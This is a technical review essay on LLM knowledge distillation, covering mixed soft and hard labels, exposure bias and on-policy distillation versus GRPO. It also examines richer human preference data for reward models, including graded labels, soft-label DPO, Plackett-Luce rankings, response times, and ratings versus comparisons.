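In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) found that adding sampled tokens to full probabilities helps, even though the full probabilities already contain everything that a sampled token does. They trained students on λ times the full-probability loss plus (1 − λ) times the sampled-token loss. In some versions λ was fixed, often at 0.95, and in others it changed from step to step or during training. The training data were the teachers' responses to about 66,000 general prompts, 50,000 mathematics problems or 157,000 programming tasks.

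The table gives average scores in percent on reasoning, mathematics or programming tests. The numbers after the names are billions of parameters:

| Teacher and student | Sampled text | Full probabilities | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 0.5 | 24.8 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 to 1 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
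| Gemma 3, 4 to 1 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 to 1.5 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 to 1.3 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Picking the best of several mixtures makes the method look better than it is, but a fixed λ also beat full probabilities by 1.7 points for the largest Qwen student, 1.0 for Llama and 1.6 for mathematics. The Gemma result is weak evidence because that student scored about 25% on two tests that mostly offer four options, which is close to what guessing would score. Wang and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, but one score was the same for every seed, so the seeds probably varied only the testing, not the training.

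Reversing the divergence while keeping the teacher's text did not work as well as mixing. KL(q‖p) gave a better average than KL(p‖q) for only three of the seven pairs, and it was nearly six points worse for mathematics.

Compared with students trained on full probabilities alone, students trained on the mixture were further from the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text but closer on their own text. The improvement must therefore have come from a drop in exposure bias that outweighed their worse training fit.

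Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing text into two kinds of steps. At a "bridge", the next token must be exact. For example, writing a minus for a plus can ruin a derivation. At a "garden", several tokens are acceptable, such as "great" or "excellent". They estimate the risk of a token by forcing it at one step, letting the teacher continue, and measuring how much more the student disagrees with the teacher afterward. In their account, training on sampled tokens concentrates the student's probability at bridges, training on full probabilities preserves variety at gardens, and training on a mixture does some of both.

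### Testing the explanation

If the teacher drew the tokens from its unmodified probabilities, they are unbiased labels. Mixing them in then does not change the population loss, even for a student too small to match the teacher, so the improvement must come from limited data or the course of training. If the teacher instead sampled at a lower temperature, which favors its top tokens, the labels are biased and the mixture has a sharper optimum. Wang and colleagues found that students trained only on sampled tokens were more certain of their next token than students trained on full probabilities. If the labels were unbiased, this suggests that the students trained on sampled tokens partly memorized individual tokens.

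The teacher's full probabilities and its sampled tokens differ least as labels where the teacher is most confident. If it gives one token 98%, the variance of a sampled label is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for two equally likely tokens. So most of the difference that sampling makes is in places where several tokens are plausible. Extra certainty where one token is clearly favored could still matter, because small risks add up over a long text.

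Several experiments by Wang and colleagues bear on whether the location of the hard labels matters:

Two of the mixtures relied more on sampled tokens where the teacher was more certain. When Wang and colleagues reversed these rules for the largest Qwen student, scores fell from 53.8 to 51.8 and from 54.3 to 51.1, slightly below the 51.9 for full probabilities alone. But the reversal also changed how much the student trained on each kind of label overall. One rule sets λ, the weight on full probabilities, to the teacher's entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a step with two equally likely tokens gets a λ of only 0.06. The student therefore trained almost entirely on sampled tokens under the original rule and almost entirely on full probabilities under the reversed one.

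Adding the same entropy term to the full-probability loss at every step raised the score of the largest Qwen student from 51.9 to 54.5, compared with 55.2 for the best mixture. For Llama, it gave 25.3, compared with 26.3. It tied with the mixture at 55.0 for one pair of programming models and achieved half of the mixture's improvement for the other. It beat the fixed mixture on both reasoning pairs. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require treating bridges and gardens differently.

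If mixing works by reducing exposure bias, it should help less when the student already trains on its own text. For Llama and the two pairs of programming models, mixing improved scores by 3.0, 1.9 and 1.2 points when students trained on the teacher's text, but by only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 points when they also trained on their own text. This supports the exposure bias explanation, although students that started from higher scores may also have had less room to improve.

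**An artificial language.** Measuring a token's risk exactly is impractical in a large model, so Wang and colleagues wrote scripted teachers for dialogue, mathematics and code with 64 tokens each. As predicted, sampled tokens gave smaller errors at the riskiest steps, and full probabilities did at the safest. But sampled tokens alone removed most of the exposure bias. For mathematics, the bias was 0.148 with full probabilities, 0.032 with sampled tokens and 0.026 with the mixture. For code, sampled tokens and the mixture were practically equal. The scripts also made the teachers confident at exactly the steps meant to be risky, and real teachers may not be confident there.

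The accompanying theorem adds little support. It bounds exposure bias by a sum of risks plus a term proportional to T(T − 1)/β², where T is the length of the text and β is the smallest probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, β can't exceed 0.00001, so for a text of 100 tokens this term is enormous unless the student already matches the teacher almost perfectly. The experiments are good evidence that mixing reduces exposure bias, but much weaker evidence that it does so by treating exact and flexible steps differently.

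### Teachers that are wrong

So far the target has been the teacher's own probabilities. If the goal is to learn the true probabilities, soft labels from a teacher reduce the variance but pass on the teacher's bias. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the teacher gives 0.8. The soft label has a squared error of 0.01, however often it is repeated. The average of n human votes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so it is more accurate than the soft label when n is above 21. The average of n answers sampled from the teacher has both bias and variance, for an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.16/n, so it is less accurate than the same number of human votes when n is above 5.

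*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024) derives the same division for training on another model's predictions when true labels are scarce. Its bound on the final error is the error from training on true labels throughout, plus an overhead for the inaccuracy of the predictions. Labeling more inputs with the same flawed model shrinks only the first part. The overhead also explains why predicted probabilities are better than hard labels even for yes-or-no outcomes, since rounding a correct 0.7 to 1 adds an error of 0.3. Xia and Wainwright recommend using the few true labels to correct the predictions before training on them.

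*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits a student's expected error into noise, bias and variance. In this decomposition, distillation increases the bias because the student approaches the teacher's probabilities instead of the correct class. Zhou and colleagues assumed, based on earlier experiments, that distillation reduces the variance.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for training examples on which the pull toward the teacher outweighs the pull toward the correct class. When the probabilities keep their original temperature, these are the examples on which the student is already more confident in the correct class than the teacher is. On CIFAR-100, when the teacher was trained with label smoothing, there were 24,538 such examples, and the student reached 74.5% accuracy. When the teacher was trained without smoothing, there were 17,408,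 and the student reached 75.1%, even though this teacher was less accurate. Leaving out all of these examples also made the student worse, so the researchers gave them less weight instead.

Hard labels can also compensate when soft labels are few. In *dataset distillation*, researchers compress a large set of images into a small artificial one and store a teacher's soft labels for many crops of each image. For ImageNet, such labels can take up 28 gigabytes, compared with 0.75 for the images. Storing fewer labels makes the crops matter more, since a crop of a cat may look like a rabbit. Cui, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Labels In!*, show that the expected squared distance between the average of s soft labels and the correct class is

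‖p̄ − y‖² + V/s,

where p̄ is the teacher's average over all crops, y is the hard label for the correct class, and V is the total variance between crops. More crops remove the second term but not the first. Cui and colleagues train first on soft labels, then on hard ones and then on soft ones again. This reached 42.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a hundredth of the label storage, nine points more than the best earlier method.

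This result doesn't confirm Wang and colleagues' explanation. The hard labels here name the correct class of the whole image, so they add information and can correct the teacher. But a token sampled from a teacher language model adds no information to the teacher's full probabilities, and it repeats the teacher's mistakes.

### The price of on-policy distillation

Having the student write its own training text is slow. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with the largest Qwen student, a training step took 8 seconds with sampled tokens, 14 with full probabilities, 15 with the mixture and 148 with on-policy distillation, even though the student wrote only about 30% of the text used in on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation with full probabilities scored 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than training with the mixture on the teacher's text for Llama and both pairs of programming models, but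 0.7 points lower for the largest Qwen student.

On-policy distillation can appear to need less computation than reinforcement learning, because the teacher scores every token, while a reinforcement learner typically gets one reward for a whole answer. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 developers, who started with a model that solved 55.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a similar score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that training on teacher-written text would need about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 prompts.

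*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with GRPO at equal computation. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It takes about 10 operations per student parameter for each token, and on-policy distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, distillation therefore requires nearly five times as much computation per token as GRPO.

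GRPO generally outperformed distillation from ready-made teachers, except when training used only mathematics problems and a single answer per prompt. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, while distillation from a teacher with 8 billion parameters peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10¹⁸. GRPO did better even on mathematics problems that the student had failed all 32 times and the teacher usually solved, where scoring every token should have helped most.

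Training took so much compute partly because students' answers kept growing until they hit the length limit, but this doesn't always happen. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a student trained with a related method picked up its teacher's more concise reasoning, so after an initial period its training steps took less time than reinforcement learning steps.

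The best teacher in the study by Liu and colleagues was a copy of the student trained with GRPO. Training that copy to 33.9% on the mathematics test took 10.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, and distilling it into the original student took 0.2 × 10¹⁸, about a fiftieth as much. Larger teachers trained in the same way were more accurate but produced slightly worse students. A teacher's closeness to the student mattered more than its accuracy, although with unlimited data and a flexible student the more accurate teacher would produce the better student.

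A developer with only one task gains nothing from this saving, because they have to train the teacher first and could simply use it. The saving matters when a developer wants one model for several tasks. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies for mathematics and programming with GRPO and distilled both into one student, with each copy scoring the answers in its own field. Distillation added about 5% to the computation used to train the copies. The whole procedure took 42% less computation than training one model on both tasks together with GRPO to the same accuracy. With four tasks, the saving was 32%. When the student was instead distilled from a single ready-made teacher, the strongest model overall, it scored zero on most of the four tasks.

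## Binary choices and richer answers to the same comparison

A teacher model can report a probability for every possible answer, but a person who compares two responses usually gives only a choice. The person could often also say how much better one response is or rank several responses, and the time they take to decide is informative because easy decisions are faster than hard ones. If people answer as the theory assumes, a reward model learns the same preferences from these richer answers as from choices alone, but needs fewer comparisons.

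### Graded preferences

When Meta's annotators compared responses for Llama 3, they also graded the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta merged the top two grades and discarded the comparisons with the lower two. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues propose keeping all the comparisons and turning each grade into a soft label. "Better" could become 1, "slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, and so on down to 0. The usual cross-entropy loss works unchanged with these labels.

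They assume only that the average grade for every pair equals the share of the population that prefers response A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Under this assumption, labels on every scale are unbiased and have the same population loss.

With limited data, finer scales help because their labels are less noisy. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and annotators use only the two grades closest to 0.7, in proportions that average out to it:

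| Scale | Grades for this pair | Label variance | Worth in binary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (30%), 1 (70%) | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (60%), 1 (40%) | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 (33%), 0.8 (67%) | 0.02 | 10.5 |

This is the best case. On the three-level scale, the variance is 0.21 minus a quarter of the share of ties, so the scale helps only to the extent that people report ties. If 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, nobody reports a tie, and the extra grade doesn't reduce the variance. Grades therefore reduce noise when individual annotators are unsure, but not when confident annotators disagree.

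Liu and colleagues prove a more general result about *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. To compute it, one assigns a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example and finds the model whose losses best match the signs. Because the signs are random, a good match shows only that the class is flexible. The complexity is the average quality of the best match, and standard bounds on the gap between training loss and population loss grow with the complexity.

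Their theorem says that a finer scale never has a higher complexity than a coarser one. The proof treats a coarse label as a fine label plus a coin toss. For example, an annotator who would give a grade of 0.8 on a fine scale answers 1 with probability 0.8 on a binary scale, and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.8. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss on the fine label is the average of the losses on the coarse labels that could replace it. With fine labels, a single model has to match the signs using these averaged losses, whereas with coarse labels the best match can be a different model for each outcome of the coin tosses, so the average best match is at least as good as with fine labels.

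The theorem doesn't say how much lower the complexity is, and it concerns a bound on the error, not the error itself. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They took 80,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset and scored them with a reward model of 27 billion parameters, whose preference probabilities served as the truth. From these they generated labels on each scale and trained two small reward models, based on Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, averaged over five runs:

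| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On familiar pairs, the scale hardly mattered, even though the binary labels were very noisy. The loss with exact labels was 0.57, which suggests that at least a quarter of the binary labels went against the 27-billion-parameter model's own preference. With so many similar pairs, these errors mostly averaged out. On RewardBench, exact labels were about five points better than binary ones, far more than the variation between runs, and just allowing ties gained about three and a half points. Perhaps RewardBench's judgments depend on features that are rare in the training data, so less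 of the noise averages out, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The gain from richer labels also depended on the loss. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with the hinge loss, which stops rewarding a larger gap once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. With unlimited data, the optimum for this loss depends only on which response more people prefer, not on how many prefer it. With the hinge loss, exact labels were only 2.2 points better than binary ones on RewardBench, and three-level labels were 0.4 points better.

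A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Moderate shares improved accuracy on familiar pairs. Llama rose from 92.2% without ties to 93.4% with 25% ties, and Gemma rose from 93.6% to 95.3% with 50%. RewardBench showed no clear pattern, as Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and Gemma did slightly worse with 50% or 75% than with none. Ties most clearly improved how well the models' confidence matched the exact probabilities. Without ties, the cross-entropy against those probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5. With 25% ties, it fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model that gives every response the same reward already has the lowest possible loss.

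### Do people's grades average out?

The annotators in these experiments were simulations that satisfied the assumption by design, so the results don't show whether real people do. The assumption seems stricter than the usual one for binary labels, although Liu and colleagues argue that it isn't. If annotators are a random sample of the population and answer honestly, the share who choose A equals the population's preference on average, almost by definition. The average grade also depends on what people mean by "slightly".

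Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a typo. Everyone prefers the clean one, but only slightly, so its average grade is 0.75 even though the share of people who choose it is 1. If people have strong preferences about another pair and split 85% to 15%, the more popular response has an average grade of 0.85. A reward model trained on grades would learn a larger gap for the second pair, while one trained on choices would learn a larger gap for the pair with the typo. Some developers may prefer the first result because it reflects how strongly people prefer a response. But the two models have different targets, so more data won't remove the difference.

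Mild answers can also shrink every gap. If 70% of people find A slightly better and 30% find B slightly better, the average grade is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, whereas binary choices would average 0.7. Label smoothing with e = 0.5 has the same effect.

To prevent such problems, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The annotators then have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. Even honest and well-calibrated predictions can break the assumption. For example, if annotators can't distinguish two equally common kinds of pairs, one where 90% of people prefer A and one where 50% do, their best prediction is 70% for both. These predictions are calibrated, since people prefer A 70% of the time across the two kinds. But a model trained on them would learn 70% for both kinds,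 while a model trained on the same annotators' own choices would learn 90% for one and 50% for the other.

Ties cause a similar difficulty. The Rao-Kupper model, an established model of ties, adds a parameter for how readily people call two options equal. If a third of people report a tie between equally good responses, then under this model a pair with a preference probability of 0.7 gets an average grade of 0.68 when ties count as 0.5. Liu and colleagues reject the model as needlessly complicated, and for an error of this size they are probably right. The typo example is more worrying. A developer could check for such errors by having separate groups of annotators give grades and choices for the same few hundred pairs, then comparing the averages.

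### Better predictions and worse text

A developer can also use soft preference labels in DPO, where Liu and colleagues' theorem still applies. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that this simple approach can produce a model that predicts preferences better but writes worse responses.

The study compares three losses for a pair of responses, A and B, where A is preferred and the soft label is p. Let h be the reward gap between A and B that the policy implies.

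- Plain DPO rounds the label up to 1 and minimizes −log σ(h).
- Conservative DPO, here with each pair's own label instead of a fixed smoothing rate, minimizes −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).
- Geometric DPO, the new method, minimizes −log σ((2p − 1)h).

At the start of training, the gap h is zero, and conservative and geometric DPO push it up with the same force, p − 1/2. For a pair with p = 0.7 this is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO. Conservative DPO stops pushing when the gap reaches 0.85, where the policy's implied preference is also 0.7. Geometric DPO still pushes with a force of 0.17 at that point and never stops completely. Only conservative DPO has the true preference probabilities as its population optimum. Geometric DPO uses the soft label mainly to set how much each pair counts.

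The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used a large version to produce the soft labels. In popular preference datasets most of these labels were above 0.95, so the researchers built pairs that were harder to tell apart. They also created a new dataset of about 60,000 pairs of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. The large PaLM 2 model then compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model:

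| Task | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Everyday plans, only labels below 0.8 | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Helpful dialogue | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

Conservative DPO was far behind on the everyday plans, although it still improved on the starting model's 24.5%. Yet it predicted preferences most accurately on average, followed by geometric DPO and then plain DPO. All three methods did well on pairs like those in the training data, where one plan came from a person and the other from PaLM 2. Plain DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on those pairs to 61.6% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans and 66.3% when GPT-3.5 had.

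The researchers explain this with a small artificial problem with 100 possible responses. The policy's probability for a response depends on the response's reward and on how common it was in the training data. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, but B was five times as common. With an accurate reward model, the policy gives A only e/5, or 0.54, times the probability of B. If the policy always writes its most probable response, as in these experiments, it writes B. Exaggerating the reward gap to 2 raises the ratio to 1.48, and the policy writes A.

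This explanation is plausible, but it also means that accurate probabilities may not be the problem. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and halving its strength has the same effect on the final policy as doubling all the rewards. Conservative DPO may have stayed too close to the starting model. The study found that plain and geometric DPO work best at different penalty strengths (0.1 and 0.3), so a fair test would also have to find the best strength for conservative DPO. The judge was the same model that had produced the labels, so the win rates show how well each method matched that model's judgments, not people's.

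Conservative DPO also did worse than plain DPO in Luo and colleagues' test with flipped labels. That result doesn't settle the question, because the smoothing itself biased the labels in that test, whereas the soft labels in the 2024 study were supposed to be the true probabilities.

### Whole rankings and their pairs

Annotators can also rank several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and split each ranking into all its pairs of responses. A ranking of three responses gives three comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these pairs with the usual loss.

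The alternative is to fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response from the full set, choosing each with probability proportional to e to the power of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge to the true rewards if this model is right and rewards are a linear function of known features. Fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance in large samples.

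The difference is easy to calculate for three equally good responses. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the precision from independent answers adds up.

- **One comparison of a random pair.** The label is a fair coin toss with a variance of 1/4, and this is also the precision that the comparison contributes.
- **A ranking fitted whole.** Picking the best of three contributes 1/3, and picking the better of the remaining two contributes 1/4. The total is 7/12, which is worth 7/3 comparisons.
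- **A ranking split into pairs.** If the three pairs were independent, they would contribute 3/4, or three comparisons. But a response that beats one of the others in a ranking also beats the remaining one two-thirds of the time, instead of half the time. This correlation raises the variance of the gradient from 3/4 to 1, and the precision becomes (3/4)²/1 = 9/16, which is worth 9/4 comparisons.

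Splitting therefore wastes less than 4% of the information in a ranking of three. The more serious error would be to treat the pairs as three separate pieces of evidence, which makes standard errors about 13% too small. Both problems grow with the length of the ranking. The same calculation for more responses, all equally good, gives the following values in independent comparisons:

| Responses ranked | Fitted whole | Split into pairs | Number of pairs |
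|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 9 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 36 |

Splitting very long rankings wastes up to a quarter of the information. In simulations with rankings of four and nine items, Zhu and colleagues also found smaller errors when they fitted the rankings whole than when they split them, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine.

Rankings save reading time. An annotator reads nine responses to rank nine, but 24 to make twelve separate comparisons. However, all nine ranked responses answer the same prompt, so the data cover fewer prompts for the same number of responses. People also struggle to keep many options in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven.

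One advantage of splitting is that it needs a weaker assumption. Suppose annotators work from the bottom up and repeatedly remove the worst response, each with a probability proportional to e to the power of minus its reward. Their rankings don't follow the Plackett-Luce model, but every pair within them still follows Bradley-Terry with the same rewards. With enough data, fitting the pairs therefore still finds the true rewards, while fitting the rankings whole doesn't. The error is small in this case: if one of three responses beats each of two equally good others 70% of the time, fitting the rankings whole would give 69.3%. Annotators who rank the top responses carefully and the rest at random would break the assumptions of both methods.

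Neither method helps with responses that are rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. The policy fails because a rare response can get a high estimated reward by chance. A policy that subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate approaches the best policy as the data grow. Rankings give more information about the responses they include, but the same failure can still occur.

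### How long a choice takes

A website can record response times automatically, with no extra effort from annotators. Psychologists have long known that people decide faster between options of very different value than between similar ones. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches the barrier for one of the options, which the person then chooses. The average speed of the evidence toward A's barrier, called the drift, is proportional to the difference in reward, so a large difference makes the decision quick and predictable.

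If one ignores the times, the choices in this model follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The times provide a second way to estimate the same reward gap. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and place the barriers at a distance of 1. Then

drift = average choice / average decision time.

For a pair with a true probability of 0.7, the average choice is 0.4 and the average time is 0.94, so the drift is 0.42. This is half the Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85, and the ratio is the same for all pairs.

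Response times add the most information when a preference is strong. The last column of the table shows how many choices without response times are needed to estimate the reward gap as precisely as one choice with its response time. These figures assume that the model is correct and the sample is large.

| Chance of preferring A | Average decision time | Choices without times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
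| 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.29 | 72 |

Choices alone can barely distinguish a 0.99 probability of picking A from a 0.999 probability, because nearly everyone picks A in both cases. Decision times help here, since the second decision takes a third less time. They add almost nothing for close calls, where it is hardest to tell which response is better. But they can still help indirectly, because a reward model can learn which features matter from the strong preferences and apply this to the close calls.

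*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) turns the formula for the drift into a training loss. The obvious loss is the average of (Y − r·t)², where Y is the choice, scored as +1 or −1, t is the estimated average decision time for each pair, and r is the reward gap to be fitted. With this loss, any error in t causes an error in r. If the estimated time is 10% too short, the reward gap comes out 11% too large.

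Their *orthogonal* loss corrects for this with a rough estimate r₀ of the reward gap, which the developer can get from the choices alone. With T as the recorded time, the loss is the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)².

If t is too short, T exceeds it on average, and the middle term removes the excess. For a single pair, the remaining error in r is the error in t times the error in r₀, divided by t, so one estimate can be poor if the other is good. With a time estimate that is 10% too short and a rough reward gap that is 20% too small, the final gap is only about 2% too large.

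Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the true weights if the model learns from choices alone, but only linearly with the orthogonal loss. Their simulation results are consistent with this. In one simulation, they trained neural networks on 2,000 pairs and varied the height of the barrier, which is the amount of evidence people require before deciding. With the lowest barrier, the mean squared error of the rewards was 13.1 for choices alone, 10.3 for the simpler loss without the correction, and 9.3 for the orthogonal loss. With the highest barrier, where choices are most predictable, the errors were 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1. They also measured how much reward is lost when the model scores the worse option higher. By this measure, the two losses that use response times were almost equal, and both were better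 than choices alone.

Sawarni and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI models had generated from text prompts. The orthogonal loss had a clearly lower error than either alternative and lost less reward when picking images. However, both the choices and the response times came from simulated annotators who followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, with an existing model of image preferences as the true reward. The experiment is good evidence that the loss works with a complicated reward function, but it didn't test whether real annotators' response times show how strong their preferences are.

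*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) tested a different loss on real decisions. The loss is the average of tg²/2 − zg, where z is the choice, scored as +1 or −1, t is the decision time, and g is the model's prediction of the ratio of average choice to average time. It doesn't need separate estimates of the decision time or the reward gap. If the drift-diffusion model is right, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices and times.

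They used an existing dataset in which 100 people had each chosen about 141 times between some money immediately and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted one model to the first 100 choices alone and another to those choices and their response times, then predicted the remaining 40 or so choices. The model with response times was wrong on 6.3% of these and the model without them on 7.5%, a difference of about half a choice per person. This is modest evidence that response times contain useful information about preferences, and it comes from a simple task with two relevant features and a separate model for each person.

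The same data also suggest that the drift-diffusion model isn't quite right. For almost 90% of the people, the model with times estimated more patience than the model without them. If two methods would give the same answer with unlimited data, their estimates should differ in both directions by chance, although small samples can also cause a consistent difference. Also, 95% of the observed times were within one standard deviation of the predicted average. By my calculation, the drift-diffusion model puts only about 80% of times in that range, so people's times varied less than it predicts.

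Basic versions of the model also imply that people take equally long to decide between two options whichever one they choose. Echenique and colleagues note that in difficult tasks, people are often faster when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly, which requires a more complicated model.

Comparisons of text add a further problem, because most of the recorded time is reading time. Developers have to subtract the reading time, which varies with the length and difficulty of the responses. Suppose that 90% of people prefer A and the average decision takes 0.73 units, but the developer fails to subtract another 0.73 units of reading. The average time doubles, the estimated reward gap halves, and the model learns a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9. Pairs of long responses would then systematically look closer in reward than they are.

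Sawarni and colleagues argue that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect on the orthogonal loss. But if the same error enters both the recorded times and the estimated average, it cancels out of the correction term T − t, so the learned gap is the average choice divided by the wrong average time, as with the simpler loss.

Differences between annotators can cause the same kind of error. Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function, except for differences captured by the input features. If a developer pools response times from many annotators, one who clicks quickly out of boredom looks like one with strong preferences. When only choices are used, random clicks just pull the estimated preference probability toward one half, but dividing by a very short response time can make the same clicks look like evidence of a large reward gap.

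## Ratings and comparisons

Developers can ask annotators to rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 7, or to choose the better of two responses. A reward model trained on ratings with squared error minimizes its expected loss by predicting the average rating, while one trained on comparisons learns from how often people choose each response. Whether the two models would rank responses in the same order with enough data depends on how people judge. Many researchers assume they would, but this may be false, whereas the agreement between hard and soft labels with unlimited data follows from the mathematics.

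### If every response has one true score

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) explicitly make the usual assumption that each response has a true score, which underlies both ratings and rankings. Annotators who rate a response report its true score plus a random error that averages zero, and annotators who rank responses follow the Plackett-Luce model with the same scores. Estimates from either format approach the true scores as the data grow, so the choice between formats depends only on noise and cost.

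It may seem that ratings must then be at least as good, because anyone who has them can turn them into comparisons, and processing data can't add information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that this argument fails for human judgments. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on an online marketplace for small jobs and randomly assigned each person to score items or compare them. They then converted the scores into comparisons, so that both error rates refer to the same kind of answer:

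| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
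| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than rating on every task, though relevance and taglines have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. People can see which of two circles is larger without estimating either area, whereas the argument for ratings assumes they compare two items by scoring both and subtracting. Comparisons also cancel out an annotator's general strictness or leniency.

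A comparison is still only one bit, so it has to be less noisy than a score to be as informative. Let σ_c² be the variance of the error in a score, and σ_o² the variance of the error in the quality gap a person perceives when comparing. Shah and colleagues prove that, with enough answers spread evenly over the items, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate in both formats, so which format is more accurate doesn't depend on the number of answers or items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the condition for each to be more accurate in terms of the two variances and the range of the true scores.

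The constants in the 2014 theorem are too loose to be useful in practice. Even in the best case, it guarantees that comparing is better than scoring only if σ_c² is more than 80 times σ_o². Standard large-sample theory gives a tighter threshold: for many items of similar quality and equal numbers of answers, comparing is better if σ_o² is below about 1.27σ_c². Scoring both items and subtracting would give σ_o² = 2σ_c², so direct comparison is better only if it reduces that variance by at least 36%. The threshold is stricter if the items differ a lot, because a comparison whose outcome is 98% certain provides only about a fifth as much information as a close one.

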